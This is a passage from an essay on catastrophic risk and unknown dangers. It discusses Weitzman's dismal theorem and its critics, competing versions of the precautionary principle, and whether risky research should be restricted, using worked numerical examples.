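A heavy tail is also different from an unforeseen type of event. A flood ten times worse than any on record is still a flood, and the insurer had floods on her list. Taleb points out that many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its scale. A new type of fault, by contrast, may never do much harm. When making decisions, Taleb does group cases he knows little about with heavy-tailed ones, but he does this as a precaution. His market data are not evidence that unlisted dangers have heavy tails.

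### The dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reached a more extreme result. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries, when climate change might have made everyone much poorer. Under certain assumptions the answer is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

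1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. In a common version of the utility function, the formula economists use for how much good consumption does, its value is 1/*c*², where *c* is consumption compared with today's. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much.
2. Nobody knows how widely future growth might vary. If growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, a collapse far from the average is extremely unlikely, but economists have to estimate the spread from limited data.
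3. Uncertainty about the spread makes the tail heavier. Suppose a collapse is six standard deviations below the average, which has a chance of about one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the true standard deviation is three times as large, the collapse may be only two standard deviations away, which has a chance of 2.3%. The overall chance is then about 0.01 × 0.023, or 1 in 4,400. Weitzman allows for every possible spread, without an upper limit, and the tail then follows a power law however much data economists collect.
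4. The value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability falls. This power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, so it is easiest to count how many times consumption has been divided by ten. With a tail exponent of 20, eleven divisions are only about 6.7 times less likely than ten, but they make an extra unit 100 times more valuable. The product of probability and value therefore keeps growing, and its sum is infinite.

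The theorem is about the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, not the expected loss. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simpler model to show when the expected loss of utility is also infinite. Suppose the probability density at a very low consumption level *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and an extra unit is worth 1/*c*^*α*. The expected loss is finite only if *α* is less than *k* + 2. With *k* at 1, it is finite when *α* is 2.5 and infinite when *α* is 3.5, so a heavy tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite.

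Weitzman thought climate change might be a case where the theorem matters. He estimated that if greenhouse gases doubled, the chance of eventual warming of more than 10°C would be about 5%, and of more than 20°C about 1%. He based the figures on 22 studies cited by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2007 and a rough allowance for carbon released by warming soils and seabeds. He called the figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

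### Putting a limit on the loss

Nordhaus objects that the theorem treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. If people believed that, they would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10^(−1,000,000). Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, likewise argues that the value of an extra unit of consumption must have an upper limit. The infinity then disappears. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one if it gives more probability to moderately bad outcomes, because the limit stops the worst outcomes from counting for much more.

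Weitzman had already included a limit in his own model. He based it on the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. If someone will pay £1,000 to reduce that risk by one in 1,000, the value is £1 million. Studies suggest the value is roughly 100 times a person's annual consumption. Weitzman thought the equivalent figure for the survival of civilisation was probably much higher, but he did not know how much higher.

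Write *V* for this figure, as a multiple of annual consumption, and *q* for the probability of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. With the utility function in step 1, the largest share of consumption that people should give up to remove the danger is

*qV* / (1 + *qV*).

Weitzman gives the middle row below as an example, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Value placed on survival (*V*) | Share worth giving up to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe |
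|---|---|
| 100 times annual consumption | 33% |
| 1,000 times | 83% |
| 10,000 times | 98% |

These answers are all finite, but they differ widely, and no record of past events can settle which value of *V* is right. He made this his main reply to the critics in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he accepts that economists can easily remove the infinity but says that the large number replacing it depends on how they remove it. He also points out that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same kind of utility function.

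Other critics, including Larry Karp, argued that the theorem has little to do with choosing a policy. If the first guaranteed unit of future consumption has infinite value, people should guarantee more than nothing, but further units have only finite value. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that nobody can guarantee consumption after a climate catastrophe. Cutting emissions only changes the probabilities, and the value can still be infinite if the tail remains heavy enough after the cuts.

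Millner also considers physical limits on warming. The possible warming by any given date may have an upper limit, because a climate that is more sensitive to greenhouse gases takes longer to warm fully. But that would not necessarily limit the harm. The damage formulas economists commonly use leave people with something to consume even if the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

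Millner finds the objection to the utility function much stronger. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, outcomes with a small enough probability no longer affect the choice between policies. Some utility functions with such a limit also avoid the enormous numbers that Weitzman expected. But changing one setting in his own example changes the value of an extra unit by a factor of about 100 million. Somebody still has to decide how bad the end of civilisation would be, which is partly an ethical question.

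These replies remove the infinity, but the result often still depends on an unknown limit. Weitzman thinks the only legitimate way to avoid this dependence is to have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. He thinks people have more of this knowledge about genetically modified crops than about climate change, because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. His argument has the same weakness as the one from cosmic rays, since it covers only crops similar enough to what nature has tried. He admits that his ranking of the dangers may be "little more than raw intuition".

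### What tail estimates can still do

Extreme-value statistics uses the largest losses in a record to estimate the shape of the tail. One method is to measure how far losses above a threshold exceed it on average, and how that excess changes as the threshold rises. Human lifespans have a thin tail, and the excess shrinks with age. According to Taleb, a woman of 79 in a rich country can expect to live another 10 years, and a woman of 90 another 4.7. Under a power law, the average loss above a threshold is always the same multiple of the threshold, so the excess grows as the threshold rises.

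He reports that market losses worse than 5 units average about 8, those worse than 50 average about 80, and those worse than 100 average about 250. The first two results imply a tail exponent of about 2.7, and the third implies about 1.7. The worst 1% of events would account for about 6% of the expected loss under the first exponent and 16% under the second. The figures are good evidence of a heavy tail, but they don't give a reliable exponent, especially since few observations lie above the highest threshold.

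Taleb applies the same pattern to wars. He expects wars that kill more than 5 million people to kill about 10 million or more on average, and wars that kill more than 500 million to kill about a billion or more. This implies a tail exponent of about 2 or less. But no war has killed 500 million people, so the second figure assumes that the pattern continues beyond the record. It can't continue forever, because wars that kill more than 5 billion people can't kill 10 billion on average when only about 8 billion are alive.

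A physical limit like this makes the expected loss finite even if the exponent is below 1. Suppose every war kills at least 10,000 people, the exponent is 0.8, and no war can kill more than 8 billion. The expected number of deaths per war is then about 720,000. If some other constraint lowered the maximum to 800 million, the expected number would be about 440,000. The record of smaller wars would look almost the same in both cases, so the limit has to come from other knowledge about the world.

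Nordhaus argues that evidence from past climates puts a secure, though fairly high, upper limit on how much the Earth warms in response to greenhouse gases. He also examined two databases of sharp falls in consumption and found that the tails of the distributions did not seem heavy enough for the dismal theorem to apply. The second result is less reassuring, because the databases cover only disasters that left an economy to measure, and a climate catastrophe might be nothing like them.

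He also suggests a way to find out whether the tail matters to a particular decision. Suppose planners ban building within 100 metres of a fault line, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. They can repeat the analysis for earthquakes expected once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the tail. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no cutoff is safe, and their answer depends on events they can't estimate.

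## Can a possible catastrophe without a probability justify a restriction?

Planners who cannot work out a safe distance from a fault line still have to decide whether to allow building near it. Supporters of the precautionary principle think people can sometimes make such decisions well without a probability, but they disagree about what the principle is. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) counts at least twenty conflicting definitions.

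### Harm, evidence and response

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and what they should do about it. Turner and Hartzell build on his scheme in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004).

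In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle, because it only rules out one excuse for inaction. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies as long as she doesn't cite scientific uncertainty as her reason. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to versions like this, but has also called them trivial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that people have often used this excuse. For example, officials disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease.

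A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) reports that they called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established the causes. They also wanted whoever proposes the activity to bear the burden of proof.

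Manson described a more extreme version, the "catastrophe principle", in order to criticise it. Under this principle, the mere possibility of catastrophic harm is enough to justify a restriction.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Don't use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes are unproven | Take precautions; the proponent must show safety |
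| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Mere possibility | Take the step that would avoid it |

Nobody can produce evidence linking an activity to a harm that nobody has described, so the catastrophe principle is the only one of these three versions that clearly covers an unknown unknown.

Turner and Hartzell distinguish four responses to a possible harm: giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and arranging in advance to repair it. Repairs are useless after an accident that destroys the Earth, and it is hard to make an accident less likely without knowing how it would happen. The main options left to someone who fears an unlisted catastrophe are therefore to give up the activity or to proceed more slowly in the hope of noticing trouble early.

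### When the restriction might also be a catastrophe

Crease's complaint about unknown unknowns applies to the catastrophe principle, since he objects to treating a mere possibility as evidence. His example is the invasion of Iraq. Rumsfeld talked about unknown unknowns when a reporter asked him for evidence that Iraq might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. Crease calls this a pretext for a war the government had already decided on, and inspectors later found no such weapons. But a war can also have terrible unforeseen effects, so Rumsfeld's opponents could have cited unknown unknowns to argue against invading.

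Manson turned this problem into a general objection, modelled on an old reply to Blaise Pascal. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelievers might suffer for ever. His critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to protect themselves. Manson argued that any precaution might likewise end in catastrophe. For example, a sharp cut in fossil fuel use could conceivably wreck the world economy and lead to nuclear war. The catastrophe principle would then forbid both burning fossil fuels and cutting their use.

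Sunstein makes the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in general. He writes that such a principle "condemns the very steps that it requires", because every regulation creates risks of its own. For example, supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could relieve hunger, while opponents fear lasting damage to the environment. If any possible harm to health or the environment is enough to rule out a policy, a government may neither allow the crops nor ban them.

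Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, went further and tried to prove that no version of the principle can guide potentially fatal decisions without breaking reasonable requirements of rational choice. This kind of conflict is easiest to see in a rule of always choosing the option less likely to kill. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, observes that people will cross a road to pick up a $10 note, although a car might hit them. Anyone who followed the rule would refuse to cross for any amount of money.

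*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) disputed three of Peterson's premises. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the logic of the proof. Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Peterson assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and compare their likelihoods, whereas the principle is meant for cases in which they can't. This weakens the proof, but it doesn't answer Manson's objection, which needs no probabilities.

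### Do the unknown effects cancel?

Both options might have catastrophic effects that nobody has thought of, but these effects cancel only if they are equal. If they are, perhaps people should ignore them and decide on the known costs and benefits. Ord and colleagues made a similar argument in reply to the worry that dropping a pencil might cause a catastrophe.

Suppose going ahead has a probability *a* of causing an unlisted catastrophe, holding back has a probability *b*, and either catastrophe would cost *L*. Going ahead then adds

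(*a* − *b*) × *L*

to the expected loss. If *L* is eight billion deaths, *a* is 3 in a billion and *b* is 1 in a billion, the difference is 16 deaths. Nobody knows *a* or *b*, but that is no proof that they are equal. A person who really couldn't tell the two options apart might reasonably treat them as equal. Usually, though, she can tell them apart.

Holding back often keeps people closer to conditions they have lived with for thousands of years, and humanity's long survival limits how dangerous those conditions are likely to be. This gives some reason to think that *b* is smaller than *a*. The reason is weaker when the existing situation is itself new, as with the rising concentration of greenhouse gases.

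People can also compare how easily they could reverse each choice. A government that refuses to release a new organism this year can release it next year, but it may be unable to recall an organism that has spread. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Patients may die waiting for a regulator to approve a medicine, and a society that gives up a technology may lose an unforeseen means of surviving some other disaster.

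The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related reply to Sunstein. The precautionary principle he criticizes leads to paralysis only if every risk counts, however small, and the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal. The sources the encyclopedia cites say that in past cases one danger typically far outweighed the other. But those cases involved known or suspected harms, such as asbestos, and the comparison is much harder for dangers that nobody has described. Familiarity and reversibility suggest which option to favor, but not how strongly. They can justify a minor precaution or a short delay more easily than a permanent ban on something valuable.

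### Planning for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids Manson's objection by limiting when people may reason from the worst case. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule would be absurd if people applied it to every decision. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on events, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, because 6 is better than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

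Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people use maximin only under four conditions. He took the first three from the philosopher John Rawls and added the fourth himself:

1. They cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust any figures they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
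4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. If a restriction might realistically cause a catastrophe, it offers no such minimum and Gardiner's rule doesn't apply. The second condition excludes many decisions about technology, because people care a great deal about a new medicine or a better harvest. Buying insurance fits the rule much better, because a homeowner hardly misses the premium and could not afford to lose the house.

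Even cautious people can disagree about what caution requires. Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying and that people could treat with iron acetate. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, some think the lake will recover without it, and some think the lake will die either way. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water. If the harm to the animals counts as −5 and the death of the lake as −12, the possible outcomes have the following values.

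| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst result is −12 rather than −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best result possible if the same scientists were right. Adding the chemical falls short by at most 5, while doing nothing falls short by 7 if the treatment would have worked, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson defends maximin as the precautionary rule. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

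Both rules need a list of outcomes. Anyone who adds a column for "something nobody has thought of" has to decide how bad it could be under each option. If the harm could be unlimited under both options, maximin can't rank them, which is Manson's problem again.

### What counts as a real possibility?

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires consistency, meaning that regulators may not justify a precaution with a version of the precautionary principle that would also forbid that precaution. He adds that they should choose the precaution with the fewest side effects, and that uncertainty should not stop them from acting when the threat is serious.

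If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a restriction, the catastrophe principle can't be applied consistently, because any restriction might also end in disaster. The regulator therefore has to set a standard of evidence that the danger she fears meets and the imagined dangers of her restriction do not. Turner and Hartzell argue that if she requires too much evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

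Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, tries to avoid both mistakes by requiring evidence that the harm is a "real possibility". Without that evidence, no precaution is due, however terrible the imagined harm. Once this threshold is met, he requires less evidence the worse the harm would be. One of his examples is cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If there are good grounds for taking the fear of catastrophe seriously, even limited evidence should be enough to hold the technology back. The fear that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health does not meet the threshold, because it seems to have no credible scientific basis.

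Hopster suggests checking whether scientists understand how the harm would happen, whether independent evidence points to it, how much experts agree, whether something similar has happened before, and whether the system is prone to surprises. He accepts that the boundary may be vague but thinks there are clear cases on either side.

He also sees a difficulty in Gardiner's conditions. People who knew nothing about an outcome's probability would have no grounds for calling it realistic. Hopster concludes that the principle is for cases where the probabilities are vague or untrustworthy, rather than missing. For example, if scientists could say only that the chance of a catastrophe lies between 0.001% and 10%, and they considered the whole range realistic, he would plan for 10%. Awkwardly, a scientist who became less sure and raised the top of her range to 20% would double the probability he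 plans for, even if she had found no new evidence of danger.

The economist's alternative, cost–benefit analysis, adds up the costs and benefits of each option, weighted by their probabilities. Hopster thinks it fails when a catastrophe's probability is unknown, because an analyst must either leave the catastrophe out or invent a precise probability for it. The philosopher John Broome replies that people should assign the best probabilities they can and use those. His advice works reasonably well when all the possible figures favour the same decision, but figures ranging from 0.001% to 10% often don't.

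Doubts about the evidence cause another problem. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and there is a 50% chance that the model is sound. Hopster would multiply the two to get 5%. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object that this is backwards, because it makes precaution harder to justify when the evidence is weaker. Hopster answers that doubt makes any one outcome less likely to pass the threshold, but may also make a worse outcome realistic. For example, if the worst sea-level rise in a forecast is one metre, allowing for mistakes in the forecast might raise the realistic worst case to two metres.

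However, the multiplication leaves out the chance that the catastrophe happens even if the model is wrong, which is included in the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to safety arguments. If the probability in that case is 4%, the total is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 7%. Hopster's 5% is correct only if the catastrophe could not happen when the model is wrong.

Any threshold for ignoring risks can also let small risks add up. Stefánsson gives the example of a regulator who judges chemicals one at a time. Suppose she ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000 and approves 1,000 chemicals, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 5%, which she would not have accepted if she had judged the chemicals together.

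Hopster's version helps little with an unlisted danger, since he excludes cases of pure ignorance. Such a danger might still qualify if there were evidence about unlisted dangers as a group. For example, NASA's record of early rocket failures is evidence that a new rocket probably has undiscovered faults, which justifies keeping people off the first flights. There is no similar record of physics experiments destroying planets.

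### Repeated exposure to ruin

Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues proposed a different limit in 2014. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, an essay on Read's website, explains that they would let the principle decide an issue only when the harm could spread through a whole system and cause irreversible ruin, such as extinction. Somebody who crosses a road may die, but the harm doesn't spread to others, so ordinary risk management is enough.

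They also appeal to repetition. A man might survive one jump from a two-storey building, but he will die if he keeps jumping. If each use of a technology has an independent probability *p* of causing ruin, the probability of ruin within *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 uses and 99% after 50,000. An analyst who judged each use separately might approve all of them. People can recover from a bankruptcy or a flood and do better next time, but after ruin there are no later gains to offset the loss.

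This is a good reason to judge a policy as a whole, but it doesn't prove the essay's claim that any ruinous action, if continued, is certain to end in ruin. If engineers halved the risk after each use, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total would never reach 1 in 5,000. The uses may also not be independent. If there is a 1% chance that a type of crop can cause ruin at all, no number of harvests can raise the total probability above 1%, and harmless harvests may be evidence that the danger doesn't exist. We can infer near-certain ruin from repetition only if we have reason to think that each use carries a real risk, and we have no such reason when the danger is unlisted. For the collider, repetition is even evidence of safety, because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years.

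Read and his colleagues apply the argument from ruin to genetically modified crops. They fear that uniform crops planted over vast areas could collapse together, and point out that nobody has long-term studies of rare effects or a clear way to do them safely outdoors. Weitzman was less worried, because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. The argument from ruin doesn't show whether genetically modified crops differ from those combinations in a way that affects the risk. A conventional variety planted everywhere might also collapse, which suggests that part of the danger comes from uniform planting rather than from genetic modification.

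Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that ignorance strengthens the case for precaution. If climate models are unreliable, he writes, the outcome could be much better or much worse than expected, and the worse cases matter more. The worse cases do matter more if, for example, damage equals the square of the warming in degrees. Warming that is certain to be 3 degrees then causes damage of 9. If the warming is equally likely to be 1 or 5 degrees, the average is still 3, but the expected damage is (1 + 25) / 2, or 13. If damage rose in proportion to warming, the extra uncertainty would not change the expected damage.

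Scientists already have strong evidence that greenhouse gases warm the Earth, so the uncertainty is about how bad a known harm will be. Read goes further, saying people can sometimes avoid new kinds of pollution without evidence that they are harmful. He rejects the charge that such precaution leads to paralysis, because staying at home forever to avoid traffic would expose a person to other serious risks, such as those from lack of exercise. He wants people to consider precaution "in the round", which is sensible but requires comparing the dangers on both sides. A person with no evidence about a pollutant has very little to compare.

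### Learning from bad surprises

Someone who is unaware of a possible danger may or may not suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete. If she doesn't, Stefánsson thinks there is no point in asking how she should respond to the danger. If she does, the question makes sense, but he reports no consensus about how she should choose.

In 2013, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin based a case for precaution on a person's own record of past surprises.

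1. She remembers that her earlier lists of possible outcomes left things out.
2. She infers that her present list probably leaves something out too.
3. She remembers that, for some kinds of action, the surprises were mostly bad.
4. A calculation that uses only the listed outcomes will therefore make actions of that kind look better than they are.
5. She can do better on average by following a rule of thumb that steers her away from them.

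Suppose a water company can keep its old purification chemical, worth 8 to its customers, or switch to a new one, which seems to be worth 10. Of 50 earlier new chemicals, 30 turned out as expected. Another 15 had unforeseen harms that cost 20 each on average, and five had unforeseen benefits worth 8 each. The average surprise was

(15 × −20 + 5 × 8) / 50 = −5.2.

The new chemical is therefore worth about 4.8, and the company should keep the old one. The manager can reach this conclusion without knowing what might go wrong. Manson's objection doesn't apply here, because decades of use suggest that the old chemical has few undiscovered effects.

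The argument depends on the record of past surprises. If the good surprises had been as common and as large as the bad ones, the average would be zero and she should switch. She must also have counted the good ones properly, which can be difficult because people investigate a poisoning more readily than an unexplained improvement in health. The new chemical has to resemble the earlier ones closely enough for their record to apply, and the old chemical must be less likely to surprise her than the new one.

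Where these assumptions hold, this seems the best case for acting against a danger that nobody has named, because it relies on evidence rather than a bare possibility. The case is much weaker for the largest catastrophes. A company that has had 15 unpleasant surprises has survived all of them, so their average cost can't be used to estimate the harm from a surprise that nobody would survive.

### Inferring safety from ignorance

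People can also make the opposite mistake to the one Crease described, by arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. The blogger Scott Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy and said that the economist Tyler Cowen had committed it. Cowen had written in March 2023 that nobody could predict the long-run effects of artificial intelligence, just as nobody could have predicted those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander replied that if an alien starship were approaching the Earth, people would not be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

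The essay on Read's website describes the same mistake in arguments about the climate. Sceptics say that because the evidence is uncertain, the danger may be smaller than people think, but they forget that it may also be larger.

A more charitable reading of Cowen is that people who can't predict a technology's effects should go by how earlier technologies turned out, and that most of those technologies did far more good than harm. This argument relies on a track record, so it doesn't commit the fallacy. It has the same weakness as Grant and Quiggin's argument, because the record can't include a technology that wiped out humanity.

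Crease also comes close to the fallacy, because no established probability supports his claim that investigating the world is far safer than not investigating it. He may still be right about most research, and there is plenty of evidence for his view in the history of medicine.

### How often have precautions been mistaken?

Critics of the precautionary principle often warn that it will lead governments to regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find such cases. They found 88 that somebody had called a false alarm, and judged that only four were: southern corn leaf blight (a maize disease), swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers'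 health.

In some of the other 84 cases, the danger was real. In others, scientists had not yet settled the question, or governments had never regulated the supposed danger. Hansen and his co-authors concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against using the principle.

The review is good evidence that critics have repeated many poor examples. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because the 88 cases were alleged mistakes rather than a random sample of regulations. Many needless rules may never have been criticised. The unsettled cases shouldn't be counted as successes either, since some could still turn out to be false alarms. Classifying the cases also takes judgement, and Tickner was already a prominent supporter of the principle who had co-edited a book on how to implement it.

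The number of mistakes is also a poor measure of the harm they do. One mistaken ban on a valuable medicine could do more harm than dozens of needless warning labels. Supporters have collected their own cases, such as asbestos, in which governments ignored early warnings. People chose those cases because the warnings proved right, so we can't use them to estimate how often early warnings are wrong.

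### Two verdicts on an earthworm

Hansson thought it could be rational to keep a genetically modified earthworm out of the soil even after its makers had answered every specific worry. Hopster's version and the argument from ruin lead to different conclusions about this worm.

Under Hopster's version, a regulator has to say what harm she fears and show that it is a real possibility. The makers have answered every worry anyone has raised, so she has no particular harm to name. She could point out that other introduced species have done unexpected damage. This is evidence that the worm might cause some local trouble, and it would justify a proportionate step such as a longer trial in closed plots. But it is not evidence that the worm would ruin the world's soil, so if the trial went well, she would have to allow the release.

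Under the argument from ruin, she would look first at how far the harm could spread and whether anyone could undo it. The worm breeds, it could reach other continents, and nobody could collect every worm. People everywhere depend on soil for food. She could therefore refuse the release without naming any harm, and a successful trial would change her mind only if it showed that the worm could not spread or cause ruin.

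The second verdict is too strong if it rests only on the worm's ability to spread, because new varieties of worm also arise and spread in nature. The regulator needs some reason to think that this worm differs from them in a way that matters, such as an ability to digest something that no natural worm can. With such a reason, she has a fair case for refusing even though she can't say what would go wrong. If the makers produced a worm that couldn't reproduce, the argument from ruin would largely disappear, and both versions would allow a small release.

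## Is restricting research different from restricting use?

A regulator can ban the release of a modified earthworm into the soil and still let its makers study it in a sealed tank. To stop the study too, she needs a further reason, which depends on how the research might do harm. The experiment itself may cause the catastrophe, as Reynosa feared the collider would, or it may go smoothly and produce knowledge that somebody later uses to do harm, as the discovery of nuclear fission did.

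### Dangerous experiments and dangerous results

If an experiment is dangerous, rules about using its results come too late. The experimenters would cause the harm themselves, possibly to people far away who never agreed to the risk. But they may be able to contain the danger, and a long run of similar experiments without an accident is evidence that the next one is safe.

If a study's results are dangerous, the laboratory's clean safety record is no reassurance. The harm also depends on someone later deciding to use the results, which a government might be able to prevent. Anyone who wants to stop the research therefore has to explain why regulating the use of its results would not be enough. In *Politics and Expertise*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2021) quotes the scientist Lewis Wolpert, who held that dangers arise only when people apply science in technology. American rules for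 experiments on people reflect a similar view. Review boards weigh the harm to the subjects but are not supposed to consider the harm that others could do with the findings.

Some experiments are hard to separate from use. One proposal for cooling the Earth is to spray sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. A trial large enough to show how this affects the climate would have to change the climate. Pamuk concludes that the size, likelihood and distribution of the harm matter more than whether it comes from a scientists' trial or from later use by a government.

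### Is it safer to investigate?

Crease claimed that investigating the world is "far safer than not investigating it at all". *Surviving a technological future* (Callaghan, 2018) likewise argues that openness in discovery is the key to surviving dangerous technologies. The best argument for this view is that people who know more can make better decisions. Economists measure this benefit as the value of information, which is how much better off someone can expect to be by learning a fact before deciding.

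Suppose a new technology would bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 10,000 if it is dangerous, and there is a 0.5% chance that it is dangerous. The expected value of using it is

0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 10,000 = −40.05,

so without more information she should leave it alone and get 0. If research could tell her for certain whether the technology is safe, she would use it only if it was. Her expected gain would be 0.995 × 10 = 9.95, and this is what the research is worth. If the research is free and harmless, Crease is right about this case.

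But suppose the research itself might cause the loss of 10,000. Then it is worth doing only if the chance of this is below about 9.95/10,000, or roughly 1 in 1,000. The research could also go wrong in other ways. The table shows how likely each failure can be before the research stops being worthwhile, assuming nothing else goes wrong.

| Failure | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| The research causes the loss | About 1 in 1,000 |
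| The research passes a dangerous technology as safe | About 1 in 5 |
| Somebody uses the technology after research has shown it to be dangerous | About 1 in 5 |

The last two limits are looser because those failures matter only if the technology is dangerous, and there is just a 0.5% chance of that.

The first limit is the hardest to check. The researchers may have ruled out every accident they can think of, but the 1 in 1,000 also has to cover accidents that nobody has thought of. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 similar experiments without such an accident to show that the chance is low enough, and nobody has that record for a new kind of experiment. They could study the experiment's safety first, but that study might carry risks of its own. The precautionary principle has the same problem, because it calls for more investigation, which can itself be a source of catastrophic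 risk. Partly for this reason, a project listed on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, set out to supplement or replace the principle.

Much research avoids the problem. For example, physicists who observe cosmic rays learn about violent collisions without causing any. Crease's claim is convincing for research like this and for experiments that people have safely repeated many times, but it is weakest for the first experiment of a new kind.

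### Studying a danger that already exists

Research can also make people safer by reducing a danger that exists whether or not anyone studies it. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *When the poison is the antidote*, Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, discusses experiments that try to make bird flu spread between people, to find out how likely it is to do so naturally. Write *P* for the chance of a disaster without the research, *F* for the fraction of that chance that would remain after it, and *R* for the chance that the research causes a similar disaster. The research changes the risk from *P* to about

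*FP* + *R*.

Research makes people safer only if the risk it adds, *R*, is less than the amount by which it reduces the natural risk, (1 − *F*)*P*. If the natural risk is 2% a year and research would cut it by a tenth, the research must add less than 0.2 percentage points a year.

Sandberg reports that high-security laboratories have about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. A research programme with ten such laboratories working for ten years would therefore have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. If an infection had a 10% chance of starting an outbreak, the programme would have about a 2% chance of causing one. If the outbreak killed as many people as an ordinary year of flu, the programme would have to prevent more than 2% of a year's flu deaths to save lives overall.

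But an outbreak could be far worse than an ordinary year. If one in ten outbreaks killed 100 times as many people as die in an ordinary year, the programme would have to prevent about 22% of a year's deaths. Sandberg concludes that a risky experiment can be justified if it is likely to reduce the overall risk, especially of the largest disasters, if the people exposed to the danger also benefit, and if others can monitor the researchers and hold them to account.

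Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani wrote the report that prompted Sandberg's post. One of them replied that safer kinds of flu research were more likely to prevent deaths, and Sandberg agreed to add the condition that no safer method would do. This condition can make a large difference. If a harmless computer model could supply nine tenths of the 9.95 in the earlier example, the dangerous experiment would add only about 1, and it would be worth doing only if its chance of causing the loss was below about 1 in 10,000.

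The collider is harder to defend in this way because physicists did not build it to reduce an existing danger.

### Clarke's case against a halt

The philosopher Steve Clarke doubts that the precautionary principle can justify halting research into artificial intelligence, nanotechnology or genetic engineering because of imagined catastrophes. In a chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009), he argues that weak versions of the principle only stop analysts from leaving uncertain harms out of cost-benefit comparisons, so they give no separate reason for a halt. Strong versions, he argues, forbid the halt as well as the research, as Manson and Sunstein had already objected, because a halt could also lead to catastrophe. A world that gave up genetic engineering might have no vaccine when a new plague arrived.

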